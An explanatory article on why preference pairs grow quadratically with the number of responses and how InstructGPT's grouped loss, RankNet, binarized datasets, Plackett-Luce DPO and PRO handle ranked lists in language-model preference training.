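# The quadratic growth of preference pairs and ranking-based alternatives to Direct Preference Optimization

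## Preference pairs, ranked lists and why the number of pairs grows quadratically

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text but not especially good at answering people, so developers train it further. Part of this training uses preferences. A person, or a program standing in for one, compares two responses that a model wrote to the same request and marks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, which trains a model directly on such comparisons without a separate reward model.

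DPO compares two texts at a time, but developers often have more than two. If a model has written K texts for one request, they form K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four texts and 19,900 for two hundred. This growth sometimes makes learning from many texts require a lot of compute. Often, though, it results from how the data is stored, and a different loss or training program avoids it.

### Where preference data come from

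The request given to a model is the *prompt*, and each text the model writes for it is a *response*. The model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another at random, according to probabilities it computes, so running it K times on the same prompt usually gives K different responses. In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues draw two responses (K = 2) and a person marks one as better, which gives a *preference pair*. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) represents each record as a triplet of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

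A model can make the judgement instead of a person. A *reward model* is trained to give a response a number predicting how well people would like it. Developers can also show an ordinary language model two responses and ask which is better. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this approach developed because human preference data was so expensive. Each judgement, whether from a person or a model, is one *label*.

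People can also rank several responses at once instead of judging two at a time. Labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), ranked between four and nine responses at once because this sped up the collection of comparisons. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, cite an estimate that most people can rank only five to nine things at a time. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cite advice to rank no more than seven. A reward model doesn't have this limit, since it can score 200 responses and a program can then sort them.

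Many preference datasets begin as lists of responses, but DPO needs pairs. According to *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026), the usual method is to keep one good response and one bad one and discard the rest. The opposite method is to write out every pair.

### From a judgement to a loss

Labelers disagree with each other. In the InstructGPT project two trained labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so it makes little sense to treat a preference as a certainty. The *Bradley-Terry model*, from 1952, treats it as a probability. Suppose each response has a hidden quality $r$. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is then

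$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A quality gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters. (The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea from two responses to a whole ranking.)

Before DPO, developers used this formula to fit a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, to make the language model produce responses with high rewards. The reinforcement learning had a brake on it: a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. The frozen copy is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the model in training is the *policy*, $\pi$. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known solution to this problem. The best possible policy takes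 the reference model's probability for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, with a normalizing constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write, so computing it exactly is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share it, Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, and so it cancels. What remains is the first term, the *score* of a response:

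$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A positive score means training has made the response more likely than it was at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score of 1.0 means the policy gives the response about 22,000 times the probability that the reference model does. In a 200-token response, a probability about 5% higher on each token is enough to produce this ratio.

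The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores assign to the judgement people actually made:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

When training starts, the policy and reference model are identical, so every score is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.693. Each training step then raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting each pair in proportion to $\sigma(s_{\text{rejected}} - s_{\text{chosen}})$. This weight is the probability, under the current scores, that the rejected response is preferred, so it is largest for pairs ranked in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

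### Counting the pairs

Each of K responses can form a pair with K−1 others. The product K(K−1) counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is K(K−1)/2. Doubling the number of responses roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

This assumes a full ranking, in which every pair has a better and a worse member. Often the data are coarser. For example, a program that checks the final answers to a mathematics problem sorts responses into right and wrong but doesn't rank them within either group. Only pairs with one response from each group are then usable, so the number of usable pairs is the product of the group sizes. Leng and colleagues, who work with such groups, note that this is K²/4 when the two groups are equal in size.

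| Responses (K) | Pairs from a full ranking | Pairs from a good half and a bad half |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 36 | 20 (groups of 4 and 5) |
| 16 | 120 | 64 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 1,024 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 10,000 |

The counts in the right-hand column still grow quadratically, but they are about half as large. An equal split between right and wrong responses produces the most pairs. If 15 of 16 responses are right, only 15 pairs are usable.

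### Four responses, six losses

For example, a labeler might rank four responses, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. If their scores partway through training are 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.0, the policy correctly ranks A first and D last but reverses B and C.

| Pair (better first) | Score difference | Probability of the correct order | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 |
| A, C | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.513 |
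| A, D | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| B, C | −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.913 |
| B, D | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.598 |
| C, D | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.437 |

The losses add up to 3.146, an average of 0.524 per pair. This sum, or the average, is the *all-pairs loss*. The misordered pair contributes 29% of it, and its push, 0.599, is more than twice the 0.269 on A and D, which the policy already separates fairly well. The other five pairs still contribute, because a correctly ordered pair with a small gap adds to the loss. The three pairs that include D would keep contributing even if D fell a good deal further.

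### How much the pairs have in common

The six losses depend only on the differences between four scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no loss. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. D's score can therefore be set to zero, which leaves three numbers, the scores of A, B and C relative to D. K responses have K−1 free differences, which is 15 for 16 responses and 199 for 200.

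Jiang and colleagues give the condition that determines the remaining differences. The differences around any triangle of responses must sum to zero, so if A to B is 0.8 and B to C is −0.4, then C to A must be −0.4. Conversely, if every pair has a value and every triangle sums to zero, then some set of scores produces all the differences.

The labels overlap in a similar way. Six separate better-or-worse verdicts could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but four responses have only 4! = 24 possible orders, so the other 40 combinations contain a contradiction. A full ranking of four responses therefore holds at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information, while six independent verdicts would hold 6. The gap widens quickly as responses are added. A ranking of 16 responses holds about 44 bits across 120 pairs, and a ranking of 200 holds about 1,245 bits across 19,900 pairs, an average of about a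 sixteenth of a bit per pair. These are upper limits, for someone who had no idea of the order beforehand. Because one comparison yields at most one bit, no procedure can guarantee a full order of 16 responses in fewer than 45 comparisons, and sorting methods come close to that.

Statisticians knew about this overlap long before language models, and they call splitting a ranking into pairs *rank-breaking*. Suppose three responses are equally good, so that every order is equally likely. The chance that A ranks above C is one half. It rises to two thirds if we know that A ranks above B, and to certainty if we also know that B ranks above C, so the third pair adds no information. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) shows that, under the Plackett-Luce model, pairs that share no member are independent, but a ranking of K responses can be split into at most K/2 such pairs.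 For 16 responses, that is 8 of the 120 pairs. The paper's alternative is to use all the pairs, treat them as independent, and scale each one down by K−1.

Treating the pairs from a complete ranking as separate observations apparently does little harm. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for linear reward models, fitting all K(K−1)/2 pairs this way still converges on the right answer as data accumulate, although fitting the ranking as a whole has a smaller error in the long run. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that naive rank-breaking, which splits rankings into pairs and treats them as independent, can give estimates that never converge on the true values. They avoid this by weighting the pairs unequally, according to which items people compared with which. The two results are compatible because Zhu and colleagues assume that a labeler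 has ranked every response and that the loss includes every pair. It therefore seems safe to train on all the pairs from a full ranking, as long as 120 pairs aren't counted as 120 independent observations.

### When preferences run in a circle

All of this counting assumes that preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Preferences based on scores are always transitive, but the pooled preferences of a group may not be. Suppose one labeler ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but when the votes are pooled, two thirds favor A over B, two thirds favor B over C, and two thirds favor C over A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a case of this kind to argue that the Bradley-Terry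 assumption wastes data. The best Bradley-Terry fit to these votes gives all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair where the data show 67%.

A single judge can produce cycles too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two language models compare the outputs of other models, three at a time, on the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test. They ran each comparison in both orders to offset the judges' bias towards one position. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4% and 8% of the cases broke transitivity, most often when the three competing models were close in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% however close the models were. A judge choosing at random for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did barely better than chance. Both judges are models from 2023, so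 the percentages are a poor guide to current judges, but cycles are probably still more common among models of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues give a similar example in which a crowd of gourmets may never settle on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, yet almost all agree that caviar is better than any of them.

Researchers usually treat cycles as noise around one true order, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's inconsistent choices may come from several orders, each coherent on its own, much as with the three labelers. If so, the extra pairs hold real information that no list of scores can express. Of the six differences among four responses, three would be free to describe cycles. For 16 responses, it would be 105 of 120. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses models that can represent cycles by giving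 a number to each pair of responses directly instead of subtracting two scores.

Standard DPO cannot represent cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), because it works with one score per response. This doesn't matter for much of the data, since preferences are always transitive when they come from a labeler's ranked list or from a reward model that gives each response one number. Cycles within a prompt can arise only when someone judges the pairs separately or combines the preferences of several judges.

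### Labels, model passes and arithmetic

Objections to the quadratic number of pairs can concern three different resource demands, and a method may reduce one without reducing another.

Labeling takes money or a judge model's computing time. A language model that compares every pair among 16 responses produces 120 labels, or 240 if it compares each pair in both orders, whereas a reward model that scores the responses one by one produces 16 scores.

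*Model passes* usually take more computation than any other part of training. A pass is one run of the language model over one response, either forward only, to compute the response's probability, or forward and then backward, to work out how to change the model. Suppose a developer stores each of the 120 pairs as its own training record, which is called *pair expansion*. Training on one record means running the policy on both of its responses, so the 120 records take 240 passes, 15 for each response. With 200 responses, pair expansion would take 39,800 passes, 199 for each response. The all-pairs loss needs only one score per response, so a program that computes each score once and reuses it needs on the order of K passes. Doing this without running out of memory takes some care, and GroupDPO addresses that problem. The reference model adds its own passes, but because it never changes, a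 developer can run it once per response and save the results.

*Arithmetic on scores* takes a subtraction, an exponential and a logarithm for each pair once the scores are known. This part does grow quadratically in the all-pairs loss, but it adds very little computation. By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 trillion operations for a single forward pass over a 500-token response. All 19,900 pair losses for 200 responses take about a million. Leng and colleagues count the model runs and the arithmetic separately. If C is the compute needed to run the model over one response, pair expansion for K responses takes on the order of K² × C, while sharing the scores takes K × C + K², where the K² term is the arithmetic on scores.

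| Expense | Quadratic when | Roughly linear when | For K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | a judge compares every pair | a reward model scores each response | 120 or 16 labels |
| Model passes | each pair is a separate training record | the program reuses each response's score | 240 or about 16 policy passes |
| Arithmetic on scores | the loss runs over every pair | the loss compares only two group averages | 120 differences or 1 |

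The rows can be combined freely. A team that scores 16 responses with a reward model and then writes out every pair needs 16 labels and 240 policy passes. A team that asks a judge about all 120 pairs and trains with shared scores needs 120 labels and 16 policy passes, which will probably cost more if people provide the labels.

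## InstructGPT: training a reward model on every pair from a ranked list

OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022, a year before DPO appeared, using a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. The reward model's loss on one pair has the same form as DPO's, with the reward $r$ in place of the score, so the growth in pairs led to the same repeated model passes that DPO users faced later. The growth in pairs also made the reward model overfit when OpenAI trained on each pair separately.

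### The ranked lists

Earlier reward models for summarizing text learned from two responses at a time. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors rated four to nine responses to each prompt from 1 to 7, then ranked them. In the labeling tool, OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and it dropped the tied pairs before training.

The training set had 33,207 prompts. About four fifths came from OpenAI's customers, and labelers wrote the rest. Each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs, so there were between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 whose last layer produced a single number instead of next-token probabilities.

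### Overfitting in a single pass

At first OpenAI pooled the comparisons from all prompts, shuffled them and trained on each one as a separate example. One pass through this dataset made the reward model overfit, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples and did worse on new ones.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains this in a footnote, which says that each response could take part in K−1 separate updates of the model. In a list of nine, every response belongs to eight pairs, and shuffling scatters these pairs across the dataset, so a single pass trains on the same response eight times and on the same prompt 36 times. OpenAI had also found that the reward model overfitted quickly when training went through the data more than once, and a single pass over shuffled pairs repeats the responses in much the same way.

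Repetition probably does harm because a large model can memorize. Suppose A is the best of nine responses, and the first update, comparing A with one other response, raises A's reward because of an unusual phrase in its text. The same phrase helps the model predict that A beats each of the remaining seven responses. The training loss falls on all of these pairs, although the model has learned nothing that would help with another prompt.

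### One batch element per prompt

OpenAI's solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together. One training step then works as follows:

1. Take 64 prompts, each with its full list of responses.
2. Run the reward model once on every response, which gives K rewards per prompt.
3. For every pair that isn't a tie, subtract the worse response's reward from the better one's and compute the loss.
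4. Add up the losses for each prompt and divide by the number of pairs.
5. Average over the 64 prompts and update the model once.

For one prompt, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}\big).$$

With nine responses, step 2 takes 9 forward passes and step 3 makes 36 comparisons. Handling each comparison separately would take 72 passes, because both responses would have to be run each time. Grouping therefore reduces the number of passes by a factor of eight, or K−1 in general. (OpenAI compares 9 passes with 36, which seems to count a pair as one pass.) A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons but at most 576 responses. OpenAI went through the training set once, in about 519 updates.

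The grouped version no longer overfitted, and OpenAI reports much better accuracy and loss on held-out data but doesn't say how much better. OpenAI also split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four of them. The models predicted the preferences of those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models were about as accurate as the labels allowed.

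### What dividing by the number of pairs does

Without the division in step 4, a prompt with nine responses adds 36 terms to the loss and a prompt with four adds 6, so the longer list has six times the influence. Lambert points out that this happens only because a longer list generates more pairs. The table shows the case where half of the prompts have four responses, half have nine, and the average loss per pair is the same for both.

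| Each prompt's total loss divided by | Weight of a prompt with 4 responses | Weight of a prompt with 9 responses | Share of the loss from 9-response prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 6 | 36 | 86% |
| K−1 | 2 | 4.5 | 69% |
| K(K−1)/2, as in InstructGPT | 1 | 1 | 50% |

OpenAI's choice gives every prompt the same weight, so each response in a list of nine counts less than half as much as one in a list of four. Dividing by K−1 instead, as the theory of rank-breaking suggests, would give every response the same weight.

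Whether longer rankings should get more weight depends on the kind of errors in the data. A ranking of nine responses can hold about four times as much information as a ranking of four, but OpenAI's loss weights the two equally. Equal weights limit the damage when a labeler misreads the prompt, since one labeler produces the whole list and all 36 comparisons may be wrong together.

Lambert presents the division as part of the fix for overfitting. It probably helped with the longest lists, but the grouping must have prevented most of the overfitting. If every prompt had nine responses, dividing by 36 would shrink every gradient by the same factor, and the Adam optimizer, which OpenAI used, would cancel almost all of that reduction by adjusting its step size. If the pairs were shuffled, each response would still be used in eight updates, even with the division.

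### The precedent in web search

The same problem had arisen years earlier in search engines, with much longer lists. RankNet, a method from Microsoft Research, trains a neural network to score documents for a search query. It learns from pairs of documents with different relevance labels, and its loss for a pair is $\log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$, which equals $-\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)$. In *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, Burges (2010) recalls that the first implementation updated the network after every pair, so training time grew almost with the square of the number of documents per query.

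*Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) described a faster method. It first runs the network on each of a query's n documents to score them. It then computes the gradient of each pair's loss with respect to the two documents' scores, and adds up the gradients for each document. Finally, it runs the network forward and backward once per document, using that document's total. Only the calculations on pairs of scores still grow quadratically with n.

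The four responses from the earlier example show what the program adds up. A, B, C and D, ranked in that order, had scores of 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.0. Their six pairs reduce to four totals:

| Response | Pushes from its three pairs | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| A | +0.310 +0.401 +0.269 | +0.980 |
| B | −0.310 +0.599 +0.450 | +0.739 |
| C | −0.401 −0.599 +0.354 | −0.646 |
| D | −0.269 −0.450 −0.354 | −1.073 |

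Each pair pushes its two members by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the four totals add up to zero. Once the program has these totals, it no longer needs the pairs.

Burges and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 web queries. The new method trained 5.1 times faster with a single-layer network and 8.0 times faster with two layers. They also timed both methods on artificial data with 4,000 to 512,000 documents per query. The slopes they report imply that doubling the number of documents multiplied the old method's training time by about 3.8 and the new method's by about 2.3.

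Their experiments also separate two changes that OpenAI made at once. Updating the network once per query, while still running it on every pair, saved almost no time. The speedup came from computing each document's score once and reusing it. Updating once per query also made little difference to how fast the network learned per pass through the data, whereas for OpenAI grouping the pairs stopped the overfitting. One likely reason for the difference is that the larger RankNet network in these tests had ten hidden units, so it had far less room to memorize individual documents than a model with 6 billion parameters has to memorize responses.

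Memory is the remaining difficulty. The 2006 method runs the network forward twice on each document, once for the scores and once for the gradients. Burges and colleagues note that a program could skip the second run by storing the network's intermediate values from the first. These values are easy to store for a small network, but they can take up a great deal of memory for a large language model with many long responses.

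### One pair out of six

Unlike InstructGPT, open datasets for DPO mostly discarded pairs. The best-known example, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), began as a dataset of lists. For each of 63,967 prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote responses, and GPT-4 scored the four side by side for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four responses form six pairs, so the full dataset has 383,802 possible pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because two responses with the same score don't make a usable pair.

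Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used this dataset to train a chat model with DPO. They kept the response with the highest average score and paired it with one of the other three at random, to add variety and make the task harder. Developers call this *binarizing* the data. The binarized version became a standard dataset, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses it, with 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. These pairs contain about 126,000 responses, so about half of the 255,864 responses that GPT-4 scored are left out. Binarizing also merges the four ratings into a single preference. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, this preference has to favor one of them.

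Keeping one pair avoids both of OpenAI's problems, since each response takes part in one update per pass and every prompt has the same weight. The saving in computation can be as little as half. Training on one pair takes two policy passes per prompt, while training on all six takes four if the program scores each response once and reuses the score, or twelve if it treats the pairs separately. Tunstall and colleagues went through their pairs three times to train the final Zephyr model, so DPO may tolerate more repetition than OpenAI's reward model did.

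Later developers mostly kept the practice. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a recipe in which GPT-4o rates four responses per prompt, and the best is paired with a random lower-rated one. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), this covered 271,000 prompts and the ratings cost about $10,000. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) describes the common pattern as generating several responses, judging them and selecting one pair. The recipe in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) also starts with four responses but pairs the best with the worst, and when scores tie it can keep two rejected responses instead of one.

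Some newer datasets are built from pairs rather than longer lists, so K is 2 from the start and there is nothing to discard. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines pairs that a GPT model judged with pairs that needed no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 of each, plus 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. For the pairs without a judge, a 32-billion-parameter model writes the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes the rejected one.

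| Source | Responses per prompt | Usable pairs per prompt | Pairs kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InstructGPT's reward data | 4 to 9 | 6 to 36, minus ties | all |
| Binarized UltraFeedback | 4 | up to 6 | 1 |
| *Tulu 3* | 4 | up to 6 | 1 |
| *Olmo 3*, pairs without a judge | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 4 | up to 6 | 1 or 2 |

Cho (2026), in *Preference Packing*, observes that almost all open preference datasets consist of pairs. Even with only two responses, training normally processes the prompt twice, once for each response. Cho places the responses after a single copy of the prompt and prevents them from attending to each other. On three datasets of pairs, this cut training time by 20% to 22%, and by an estimated 37% to 49% if the freed memory is used for larger batches. The method also works for longer lists, but it can slow training when the responses are longer than the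 prompt, as they often are for reasoning models.

A few datasets do keep several pairs per prompt. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts. Nearly every prompt has one accepted response, usually written by an expert, and most have two or three rejected ones. The number of pairs grows only linearly with the number of responses, because nobody ranks the rejected responses against each other. But training on these pairs in shuffled order would still update the model on the same accepted response two or three times per pass, and a prompt with three rejected responses would count three times as much as a prompt with one. Grouping each prompt's pairs and dividing the loss by their number, as OpenAI did, would remove both effects.

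## The ranking as a single observation: Plackett-Luce DPO and PRO

OpenAI's labelers ranked whole lists of responses, but the reward model's loss split each list into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model assigns a probability to the whole ranking, so a list of nine responses can be treated as one observation instead of 36 overlapping ones. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO from this model in an appendix. In theory, training on the full ranking extracts slightly more information than training on the pairs, but it relies on an assumption that fails when some responses are near-copies of others.

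### Picking the best remaining response

Imagine a labeler who builds a ranking from the top down. The labeler picks the best of K responses, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one response is left. Plackett-Luce assumes that at every stage the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its hidden quality. If response 1 is the best and response K the worst, the probability of the ranking is

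$$P(1, 2, \dots, K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

There are K−1 stages, because the last response has no competitor. With two responses there is one stage, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The formula requires a strict order, so ties need separate treatment.

To get a loss for the policy, Rafailov and colleagues replace $r$ with DPO's expression for the reward, $s + \beta \log Z(x)$. Its exponential is $Z(x)^\beta e^{s}$. At each stage the factor $Z(x)^\beta$ appears once in the numerator and once in every term of the sum below it, so it cancels, just as it does for a pair. The negative logarithm of what remains is the loss:

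$$\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Big( \log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j} \; - \; s_k \Big).$$

### The four responses as one ranking

In the earlier example, a labeler ranked four responses A, B, C, D, and their scores partway through training were 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.0. The ranking has three stages.

| Responses still available | Picked | Probability of that pick | Loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A, B, C, D | A | 0.402 | 0.911 |
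| B, C, D | B | 0.302 | 1.197 |
| C, D | C | 0.646 | 0.437 |

The total is 2.546, so the policy's scores give this ranking a probability of 7.8%. Before training, all 24 orders are equally likely and the loss is log 24, or 3.178. The middle stage has the largest loss because the policy scores C above B. The last stage has only C and D left, so its loss is 0.437, the same as for that pair in the all-pairs loss.

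A program can compute all three sums in one pass from the bottom of the list to the top. D contributes $e^{0} = 1$. Adding 1.822 for C gives 2.822, adding 1.221 for B gives 4.044, and adding 2.718 for A gives 6.762. Each stage's loss is the logarithm of its running sum, minus the score of the response picked. With 200 responses, this takes 200 exponentials and 199 logarithms, and the program forms none of the 19,900 pairs.

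This saves very little, because model passes dominate the cost and an all-pairs loss that reuses each score needs no more of them.

The two losses also train the policy in much the same direction. Under Plackett-Luce, the upward push on a response is 1 if the labeler ever picked it and 0 otherwise, minus the sum of its probabilities of being picked at each stage where it was available. For B, this is 1 − 0.181 − 0.302 = 0.517.

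| Response | Push from the all-pairs loss | Push from the Plackett-Luce loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | +0.980 | +0.598 |
| B | +0.739 | +0.517 |
| C | −0.646 | −0.366 |
| D | −1.073 | −0.750 |

Each push in the right-hand column is 57% to 70% of the one to its left, so the two columns differ mainly in overall size.

When all scores are zero, the all-pairs loss pushes the best response up as hard as it pushes the worst one down. Plackett-Luce pushes the best up by 1 − 1/K and the worst down by 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, because the worst response loses at every stage. This difference grows with the length of the list, and with 16 responses the pushes are +0.94 and −2.38. Early in training, then, much of the effect of the Plackett-Luce loss is to make the worst responses less likely. A developer who cares mostly about the top of the list might prefer to emphasize the best responses instead, which weighted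 losses such as LiPO can do.

### PRO

A month after DPO appeared, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar loss, PRO, in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. They derived it by extending the pairwise loss to compare one response against many and repeating this down the ranked list. They then noticed that the result resembled Plackett-Luce.

PRO differs from the Plackett-Luce form of DPO mainly in its score, which is the response's average log-probability per token under the policy. PRO has no reference model, so its ranking loss does not keep the policy near its starting point. Song and colleagues therefore add a supervised loss that trains the model to reproduce the best response. For K responses, the weight of this supervised loss is 0.05(K−1)², which is 0.05 for two responses, 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five.

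PRO also adjusts for how much better one response is than another, as judged by a reward model. At each stage, it multiplies every losing response's score by the gap between that response's reward and the winner's, and multiplies the winner's score by the largest of these gaps. The downward push on a losing response is then proportional to its gap, so a response almost as good as the winner gets almost no push.

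For their experiments, Song and colleagues added responses from other models to each pair in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. A reward model then ranked each list of responses. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, and used a different reward model to score its answers out of 100.

| Training method | Original pairs | With a third response from Alpaca-7B | With a third response from ChatGPT |
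|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised training on the best response | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

PRO scored highest on the original pairs and on the lists with a ChatGPT response, where it nearly matched ChatGPT's own 68.5. DPO was slightly ahead on the lists with an Alpaca response. But the added text seems to have mattered much more than the choice of loss. Adding a ChatGPT response raised PRO's score by 12.6 points and that of plain supervised training, which uses only the top response in each list, by 15.0.

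In another, more direct test, Song and colleagues kept only the first stage of the loss, which compares the best response with the others, and dropped the rest of the ranking. The score fell by 0.6 points on the Alpaca lists and 0.2 on the ChatGPT lists. So the order of the second and third responses contributed very little, and PRO's lead of almost 4 points over DPO on the ChatGPT lists must have come from something else.

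The supervised loss and the reward gaps were substitutes for each other. Removing either one barely changed the score on the three-response lists, but removing both cut it from 68.0 to 43.2 on the ChatGPT lists and from 58.7 to 32.3 on the Alpaca lists. On the Alpaca lists, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 22 to 2. Evidently, a ranking loss on raw log-probabilities can badly degrade a model when nothing anchors it. In DPO, the reference model normally helps to anchor the model being trained.

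Song and colleagues also tried lists of up to five responses. Longer lists mostly gave better results, though adding more responses from ChatGPT helped more than adding more from Alpaca, which made little difference. Variety also helped, since lists of four with one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, did better than lists of four with two from Alpaca. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of length, because the weight on the supervised loss was 16 times larger for five responses than for two.

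### A test at equal training steps

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) compare the two forms of DPO more directly in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They had five models answer each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked the answers with a reward model, and kept only the rankings in which neighboring rewards were well apart. They then trained three models with pairwise DPO and with Plackett-Luce DPO for the same number of steps. To measure success, they ranked the responses by the trained model's length-adjusted log-probabilities and computed the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the target. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order.

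| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| Pairwise DPO | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |

Plackett-Luce did better every time, by 0.005 to 0.014. Even this small lead may be partly due to how the comparison was set up. If each training step used the same number of records for both methods, the ranked version had two and a half times as much text to learn from, because it processed five responses per record and the pairwise version processed two.

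Models that ranked answers better didn't always write better ones. Haldar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare the trained models' answers with those of the untrained models on 805 AlpacaEval instructions. Plackett-Luce DPO won between 49% and 69% of these comparisons across four models, and had the lowest win rate of the four ranking methods on every model.

On three of the four models, the best method was one the paper proposed, with win rates of 55% to 95%. It gives each place in the ranking a fixed weight and raises the weighted sum of $\sigma(s)$ over the responses. With the paper's settings, the weights for four responses are +0.50, +0.25, −0.11 and −0.64. This loss also needs only K scores and no pairs. Because $\sigma$ is nearly flat at both ends, the loss barely changes a response's score once that score is far from zero, whereas the Plackett-Luce loss keeps pushing down any response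 that still has a good chance of being chosen at a stage.

### How much information splitting loses

Statistical theory also predicts a small advantage for whole rankings. Zhu and colleagues analyze a simplified reward model in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features of a response, with the weights learned from $n$ rankings. One of their estimators fits each ranking as a whole, and the other splits it into K(K−1)/2 pairs, as InstructGPT did. They measure error as the typical gap between the predicted and true differences in reward between two responses.

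Apart from a small regularization term, their bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ and have the form

$$\text{whole ranking: } C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_K^2\, n}}, \qquad \text{split into pairs: } C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma_2^2\, n}}.$$

$C$ is a constant. The two $\gamma$ terms shrink as the possible range of rewards widens, because labelers' choices between very unequal responses are so predictable that they reveal little.

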